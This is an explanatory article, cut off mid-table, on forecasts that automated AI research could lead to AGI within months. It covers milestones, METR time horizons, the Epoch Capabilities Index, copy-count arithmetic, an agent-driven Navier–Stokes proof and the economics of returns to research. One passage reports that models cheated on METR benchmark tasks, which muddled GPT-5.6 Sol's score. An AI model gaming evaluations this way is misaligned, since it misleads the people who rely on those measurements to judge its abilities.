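# Could human-level language models lead to AGI within months, and what would slow the transition?

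## What counts as a human-level language model, and what would make it AGI?

A language model is a program that predicts how a sequence of text should continue. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all run on such models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. The companies that build language models now use them for much of the research behind the next generation. If a model matched the human researchers, its successors might be developed faster, and some forecasters think AGI would follow within months. Others expect it to take years, because research also needs computing power, new hardware, human judgement and the consent of people and institutions.

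A good part of the disagreement is about definitions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast built on a simulation of AI progress, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which a change in wording moved the median forecast by almost seventy years. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations.

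### How a language model learns and works

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, having it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely. After trillions of these corrections, the model has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. They now rely heavily on tasks that software can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of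 Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with a number of recent improvements, above all in coding and mathematics. The method is much harder to apply to tasks for which nobody can write an answer key, such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

On its own, a model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that treats some of its output as commands to run a program, open a file or search the web. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects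 they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Why "human-level" and "AGI" are different thresholds

For this question, a human-level language model is one that does the computer-based work of AI research about as well as a good human researcher. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the January 2026 report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes writing code, thinking of experiments, running them, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. A model could do all of this well and still be a poor lawyer or manager, while AGI would have to be good at those jobs too.

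There are reasons to expect AI to match the best human experts in AI research before it does so in other fields. Nearly all AI research happens on a computer, many of its results are numbers that software can check, and the people who train the models know the work well and have a strong incentive to automate it. Few other professions meet all these conditions. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a widely followed podcast on AI, predicted in November 2026 that AI as good as the best humans at AI research was "a couple of months away". He predicted AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier, a date Salvaggio also quotes. So even a forecaster who thinks the research threshold is very close allows that general ability could come years later. People also disagree about how far skill at AI research would carry over to other work.

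### The milestones in between

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the word AGI because people define it too differently, and instead forecasts a series of narrower milestones.

The earliest milestone is the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the more exact test from the December 2025 version of their model, a present-day company trying to build AGI replaces all its human coders with the AI, which may use 5% of the company's computing power. The AI qualifies if the project goes as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI. The comparison is with *unaided* humans, so companies could still employ programmers after an automated coder exists, since people and AI together may do better than either alone.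 Older forecasts often use a higher bar, the "superhuman coder". AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* required such a system to do coding tasks at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer, so dates for it do not translate directly into dates for an automated coder.

The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which needs research taste as well as coding skill. Research taste is the ability to choose worthwhile ideas and experiments and to learn from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. In the model, a SAR passes the automated coder's test and, with a further 1% of the company's computing power, chooses experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of copies of the company's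 top researcher. A human-level language model is a little below this level, since it needs far more judgement than an automated coder but only has to match a good researcher, not the best one.

After the SAR, the AI Futures Project lists a superintelligent AI researcher, which exceeds the top human researcher by twice the margin between the top researcher and the median one. The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. To qualify, it must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It doesn't have to do all of these jobs at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. TED-AI is the closest milestone to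 AGI as defined above, though if anything it is slightly more demanding because it is compared with top experts. After TED-AI comes artificial superintelligence, which has the same doubled margin over the best humans in virtually all intellectual work.

Part of this order follows from the definitions. A SAR has to be an automated coder, and an AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would presumably beat them at AI research. But the definitions don't determine how far apart the milestones are, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own conversion of research ability into general ability is very rough.

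### What goes into AI progress

Better models come from four main inputs. Research labour is the work that people, and increasingly AI, do to devise and test improvements. Experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory uses for those tests, typically to train many small models and see whether an idea works before trying it in a large one. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Data includes text, as well as the tasks and automatic graders that reinforcement learning needs.

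Labour and experiment compute together produce more efficient methods, and a more efficient method gets the same performance from fewer calculations. Forecasters combine the two routes to a better model in one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods and data

Suppose a company quadruples its training compute and also finds methods that are three times as efficient. Its effective compute has risen twelvefold, because with the old methods it would have needed twelve times as many calculations to train an equally good model. The formula also covers the case that worries people most, in which the supply of chips stays fixed and only the software improves.

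It also simplifies by treating a better algorithm and a larger data centre as interchangeable, which they may not be for every ability. Data is also hard to fit into it. The AI Futures Project assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, but Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, suspects that modelling data properly would push the expected dates back a little. A new method also has no effect until somebody trains a model with it. Lifland and colleagues added that delay to their simulation in August 2026, which made very fast transitions less likely.

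### Two yardsticks: time horizon and the ECI

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and measures or estimates how long each takes a human expert. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the human's time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours. The model may need only minutes, and it may well fail at other kinds of five-hour work.

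Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. But the 95% confidence interval for the twelve-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

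Cheating by models has made time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

More fundamentally, Cotra questions whether a "one-year horizon" describes a distinct ability. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a project that takes one person a year is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If that holds generally, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might, with good enough organisation, make headway on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a large project well is long and difficult work. So nobody knows what horizon an automated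 coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues now also base forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The second yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, covers a wider range of tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, fits a single statistical model to the scores of many AI systems on many benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, each AI system has a capability C, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

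expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can compare a recent model with an old one even if every test the old one took is now too easy to be informative. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

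The ECI shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and the benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In a related analysis, though, it cautioned that the measures on which it could detect an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

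### Where models stand in December 2026

The best models can now complete well-defined technical tasks that would take a person days. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, known as the time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. If "human-level" means completing a bounded, checkable task that would take an expert days, it is fair to say that models are already there, though they may fail half the time on tasks as long as their time horizon.

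Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time-horizon estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Real tasks are only partly specified and depend on other people's work, so a large gap is not surprising, but a gap this large is a reason for caution when using benchmark horizons to judge how much of a job AI can do.

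The automated coder has probably not arrived. Anthropic reported in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems, but people still directed that work, and an automated coder would replace them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated in August that programmers were working about twice as fast, whereas Lifland and colleagues associate an automated coder with a twentyfold speed-up. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability, but still judged it unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier projects that take several weeks. METR (2026) wrote in September that its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at checkable tasks but, with some uncertainty, unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Although these systems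 fall short of the milestone, their effect is already large. METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical pace, mostly because of AI.

Current models fall short of a good human researcher mainly in judgement. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a routine task for its own staff, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished conference papers, and the papers' human authors graded the agents' work. The agents coped with the engineering but did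 not change course when an approach had plainly failed. Such results date quickly, and CSET notes that companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so public tests may lag behind what the laboratories have.

Current models are further from AGI than from the research threshold. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, so a fair share of routine office tasks is within reach. Models are weaker at learning on the job, which employers expect of new hires. A benchmark built on a complex board game, introduced in July in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), suggests that they struggle to improve through experience. In the most direct test so far, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None of them, including the two at the top of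 the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

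## Why think the step could take only months?

The argument for a fast transition begins at a point that current models have not reached, where a model could do the job of a researcher on an AI company's staff. From there it runs as follows:

1. A company develops a human-level language model.
2. The company can run a great many copies of it, faster than people work, on chips it already has.
3. The extra labour finds better algorithms, data and training methods sooner than the human staff would have.
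4. These improvements produce models that are better researchers, cheaper to run, or both, so the automated workforce grows without new chips.
5. The cycle repeats, and each round is quick enough for years of ordinary progress to fit into months.
6. The resulting models are good at nearly all intellectual work, not only at AI research.

If all six steps hold, AGI follows within months of the first human-level model. These steps don't determine when that model will arrive, so a person could accept all of them and still not expect AGI before 2040.

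### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to AI 2027

The central argument dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes his conclusion that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

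Good's argument starts with a machine that already outclasses everyone at everything, which is more than AGI. It also doesn't establish how fast improvement would be, since a machine able to design a better one might take twenty years to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, later made speed the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which examines how much extra ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

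The modern version has a lower starting point, needing only one competent AI researcher that a company can copy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people at OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out the argument in its current form. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds AI systems that enlarge it further. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better algorithm to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Older technologies have also helped improve themselves, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of its next generation it would produce. As AI takes over more of the tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger part of the process.

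*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known scenario that puts dates on this step. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027. The company runs 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose them.

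By June, algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as it would be without AI. Overall progress is only about five times as fast, because half of it used to come from adding computing power, and OpenBrain's supply of chips grows no faster than before. In September, the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which is a better AI researcher than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Together, the copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Artificial superintelligence arrives in December, four months after the Superhuman AI Researcher, and AGI as defined here would fall between the two.

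So the scenario gets to months even though it assumes that a thousand times the labour gives much less than a thousand times the progress. Its multipliers come from a companion forecast, *Takeoff Forecast*, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) first estimated how long human researchers would need for each step without AI help or additional training compute. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone, and ran a simulation in which the speed-up rises gradually between milestones.

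| Step | Human researchers alone (median) | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Gap between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months |

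Research that would take humans more than a century is finished in about 13 months. But the inputs are guesses, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and colleagues also thought it plausible that events in the scenario would go up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the 13 months would become more than five years. The table is best read as showing that a transition of months does not require absurd assumptions, though it can't show that the assumptions are right.

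The scenario's dates were also earlier than its writers' median forecasts. They chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year, and they have revised their forecasts since. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. But a late start would not by itself count against a fast transition afterwards, because the forecast for the later steps assumes the superhuman coder already exists.

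### How many copies could a company run?

The premise about copies is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Models produce text in tokens, so a rough count is

number of copies = tokens the company can generate per day ÷ tokens needed for one researcher's day of work

Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. To estimate how many tokens a researcher's day of work would take, they used a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they say this could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

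Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* had already reached a similar answer in 2025. Epoch estimated a total of 19 trillion tokens a day from the company's hardware (equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models) and ChatGPT's traffic. It converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first was based on human thinking speed. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. The second was based on GPT-5's token use. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million over an eight-hour day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

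Future agents may use more tokens than this. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves open whether their use will stay between the low millions and low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. The table below divides the same 10 trillion tokens a day by a range of values for tokens per workday.

| Tokens per researcher-day | Basis | Copies |
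|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 42 million |
| 500,000 | AI research benchmark (Chan and colleagues) | 20 million |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks, upper end (Epoch AI) | 1.25 million |
| 30 million | "Low tens of millions" (*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*) | 330,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that all the frontier laboratories together have on the order of 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. The lowest figure in the table is more than thirty times that. A company also has customers to serve, but if it gave only a tenth of its capacity to research, it would still have 33,000 automated researchers at the lowest figure.

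These estimates assume that a human-level model would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. If it needed ten times as much per token, every figure would fall by a factor of ten. The number of copies also overstates how much research they could do, because copies may duplicate one another's work, and Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Still, the estimated workforce is large enough that the argument would hold even if the estimates were much too high.

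Companies are still far below these numbers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. One reason is that agents need supervision, and a person can only intervene in so many projects at once. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. A model that worked as well as a good researcher would need much less supervision, so the number of agents would depend mainly on chips. This is why the human-level threshold matters so much to the argument.

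The AI workforce could also grow without more chips. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A fixed budget would buy a hundred times as many copies after about two years at the slower rate, or about eight months at the faster one. Part of the fall in price came from better hardware, so reaching that number through software improvements alone would take longer.

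### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI has already used many AI agents in parallel on a hard research problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, running at once on an unreleased model, proved that it can. When a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The agents took 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

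If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or 110,000 eight-hour days. They produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 1.2 million per agent for every eight hours, which is well within the range in the table. That is about 0.4% of what OpenAI could have generated in the same time at 10 trillion tokens a day, although tokens from a more capable model may take more computing to produce. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". A company that spends billions on computing could afford to repeat that many times.

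The run also shows how quickly a company can put a software improvement to use. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, four days before the effort started. When a further-trained version became available partway through, staff switched the agents to it.

People steered the work a fair amount. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff picked the problems and set some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each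 group and pass them to the others.

The agents also built on human mathematics. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach the agents used. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted it after learning of progress that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had made. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before its release. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had to work out less of the direction themselves, but they still had to complete the proof.

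The run is strong evidence that a company can afford and coordinate thousands of agents on one intellectual problem. It is weaker evidence that the same number of agents would speed up AI research. Agents working on mathematics need little beyond reasoning and some code, and they can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct. AI researchers usually have to run experiments to test ideas for training better models, and 10,000 automated researchers would compete for the same chips.

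### Would a model trained on human text stop near human level?

The cycle needs successors that are better than the first human-level model, but there is reason to doubt that language models would supply them. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, so its output should approach the best human work and then level off. On this view, it is a mistake to extrapolate the steep improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond human ability, because human text sets a ceiling. Chess engines are different because human skill is an arbitrary point on their scale, and an engine that is improving fast will soon pass it. If so, language models could change the economy a great deal while staying roughly human-level at each task, and the transition to something far beyond that would take several years.

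Part of this objection can be answered even if models are only pretrained. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, for example, a model would have to work out how the experiment came out. And copies that level off at human ability can still work fast and in huge numbers. The objection therefore weakens the claim that each generation would be a better researcher than the last much more than the claim that there would be more researchers.

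Reinforcement learning is a more direct answer, because it rewards a model for succeeding at a task, whether or not any human would have done it that way. *AI 2027* describes one way to build on this. Developers first "amplify" a model by using much more computing power on each answer, for instance by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best results. They then "distil" the outcome by training a new model to reach the same results faster and with less computing power, and repeat the process with the new model. AlphaGo learned the board game Go this way, with a search through possible moves as the amplifier, and became better than any human player. Similarly, the language-model agents that produced the Navier–Stokes proof could not have reached it by imitation alone, because the literature contained the general approach but not the proof.

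If models trained to imitate people stopped improving at around human level, automated research might still find a way past that ceiling. Human researchers worked out how to train language models by reinforcement, and a few million copies of a human-level model could search for the next method. The ceiling would last only as long as that search, though nobody can say how long that would be if finding the method took many large experiments.

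How far these answers apply depends on how well the work can be graded. Much of AI research is nearly as easy to grade as mathematics or code because, as Chan and colleagues point out, agents can make a change, observe the result and keep what speeds up their own progress. In biology and many other fields, feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. Even within AI, research taste is hard to grade. *AI 2027* assumes that models become good enough at judging subjective work to grade one another, and much of the scenario's later speed depends on that assumption.

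Kokotajlo and Lifland were less sure than the story makes them seem. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have a top researcher's judgement, or very nearly. They gave a 55% chance that it would fall short but that new training tasks could close the gap, though these might need more computing power. They gave the remaining 30% to the gap being a scientific problem that requires new methods, which human researchers might need two to fifteen years to find. In that case, AI would shorten the search by helping with coding, but it would still lack the judgement of a top researcher.

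The claim that language models level off near human ability is now much weaker for mathematics and code. It is still a serious reason to expect research judgement, the main weakness of current models, to improve more slowly.

### Where the argument is most open to dispute

The premise about copies is the most secure because even the lowest estimate exceeds the human workforce, though the estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred. It is less certain that one model will soon do everything a good researcher does. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the frictions that could slow the process, and acknowledge there is little data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

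The sharpest disagreements are about what the extra labour would achieve. Experiments need computing power, which a software-only process would not increase. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so whether progress speeds up or fades depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more, so a company could complete at most four rounds of the cycle in a year if every round needed one. Developers can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much either would help.

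The premise that general ability would follow is the least directly tested. Most of the evidence for rapid self-improvement comes from mathematics and software, but AGI would also have to do work for which a good grader may not exist.

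## When does AI-driven research speed up instead of slowing down?

Automated research speeds up when its workforce grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Economists have long studied a version of this relationship, and AI forecasters have adopted their model.

### Why ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to try the easiest and most promising ideas first, so later improvements usually take more work. The standard example is Moore's law, the tendency of chip density to double every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found research productivity falling sharply in many other industries and firms. Economists have argued about the finding, but Clancy, in a review for the OECD also titled *Are ideas getting harder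 to find?*, found considerable consensus about what the data show.

Research can still speed up as ideas get harder to find. Over forty years of Moore's law, chip density doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore yielded nearly five doublings of density. Denser chips did not add researchers, so the workforce grew only as fast as companies hired. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, the workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work.

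Automated AI research would have roughly this property, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies.

### The research production function

A production function is a formula that relates what goes into an activity to what comes out. The usual one for research goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, adapt it to AI by including experiment compute as well as labour:

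growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × F^λ

F = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

- A is software efficiency. When it doubles, a given result takes half as many calculations.
- F is research effort, which combines experiment compute K with research labour L.
- ε, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute in that effort.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.
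- λ measures how well research can be done in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. If it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste.
- θ only sets the units.

The second line has the Cobb–Douglas form, in which extra labour can partly make up for missing compute, but each addition helps less. If ε is two-thirds, a laboratory that can't get more chips needs eight times as much labour to double its research effort. The real limit could be stricter, with extra labour achieving almost nothing once chips run short.

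### Why the threshold is r = 1

Suppose for the moment that experiments need no compute, so that research effort is just labour. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of automated researchers then rises in proportion to efficiency, and L can be replaced by a constant times A:

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

The term A^λ comes from the growing workforce and A^(−β) from the growing difficulty. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If β is larger, progress continues but slows down. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research:

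r = λ / β

Progress accelerates when r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A single automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. With two researchers and then four, these doublings take 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then needs three papers and takes 1.5 months, the third takes just over a month, and each later one is shorter still. Taken literally, this sequence reaches infinite efficiency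 after eight months, so the pattern must break down before then.

The two cases correspond to r of about 0.63 and 1.7. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled by then. If parallel work loses no value, each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until the pace has changed tenfold |
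|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 13 (ten times slower) |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 20 (ten times faster) |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 10 (ten times faster) |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 7 (ten times faster) |

The further r is above 1, the less software has to improve before research becomes much faster. With r at 1.9, the pace is ten times faster once software is about 130 times as efficient as at the start. With r at 1.2, the same speedup takes a millionfold improvement, and nobody knows whether software can improve that much. Eventually r has to fall below 1, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit just above human level. They note that the first systems able to automate AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that software could still become much more efficient.

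The transition could also be fast with r below 1. Full automation would suddenly increase research labour, and progress could be very quick before slowing down. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, software efficiency first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. If AGI were only a few doublings beyond a human-level model, that would be enough to reach it. An r above 1 matters more if AGI is a long way off, or if the initial increase in labour has less effect than they expect.

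### What is lost when researchers work in parallel

The table is calculated as if twice as many researchers made progress twice as fast. But researchers duplicate one another's work, and some steps can't start until others have finished. This loss has rarely been measured, but *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports a λ (the exponent on research effort) of 0.39 for the chess program Stockfish, using the number of tests its developers ran as the measure of effort. At that value, ten times as much effort makes progress about 2.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about 15 times as fast.

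A company could avoid some of the loss from duplicated work by running each copy of the model faster instead of running more copies. However, a copy thinking at ten times normal speed would still have to wait for experiments.

With the loss included, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress still accelerates only when r is above 1, but it does so more gradually when λ is low. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and the pace increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which they estimate would take roughly a year and a half if nothing else gets in the way. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them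 to data too sparse to separate λ from β. With the same r, a tenfold increase takes about 12 doublings if λ is 1 and about 24 if λ is 0.5.

A deeper problem is that the model sets no limit on how much work researchers can do at once, so it implies that infinitely many of them would finish everything immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not do that in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments. They describe an alternative model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra effort can achieve. It gives more sensible results, but its parameters are harder to estimate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the related point that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop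 shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, progress might still be faster than exponential, but without the runaway growth the simple formula predicts.

### How researchers have estimated r

Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research, so the estimates come from human research. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown.

The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers record how much playing strength each new version gains. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho converted those gains into equivalent savings in computing power, giving about 255 measurements to compare with the daily number of tests. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r is probably a little below the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration, though it could quite possibly be above it.

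Estimating r by dividing one average growth rate by another can be very misleading. In the chess data, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data. This method tends to fail when parallel work loses much of its value, as it did here. In other areas, though, researchers often have little more than average growth rates. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide 28% annual progress by 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. They get an r of about 4, which they say to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

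For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had one average rate of progress. They combined it with the number of people publishing in the field and with deliberately loose starting assumptions about the parameters.

| Field | Progress in efficiency | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 55% a year | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.1 |
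| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.4 |
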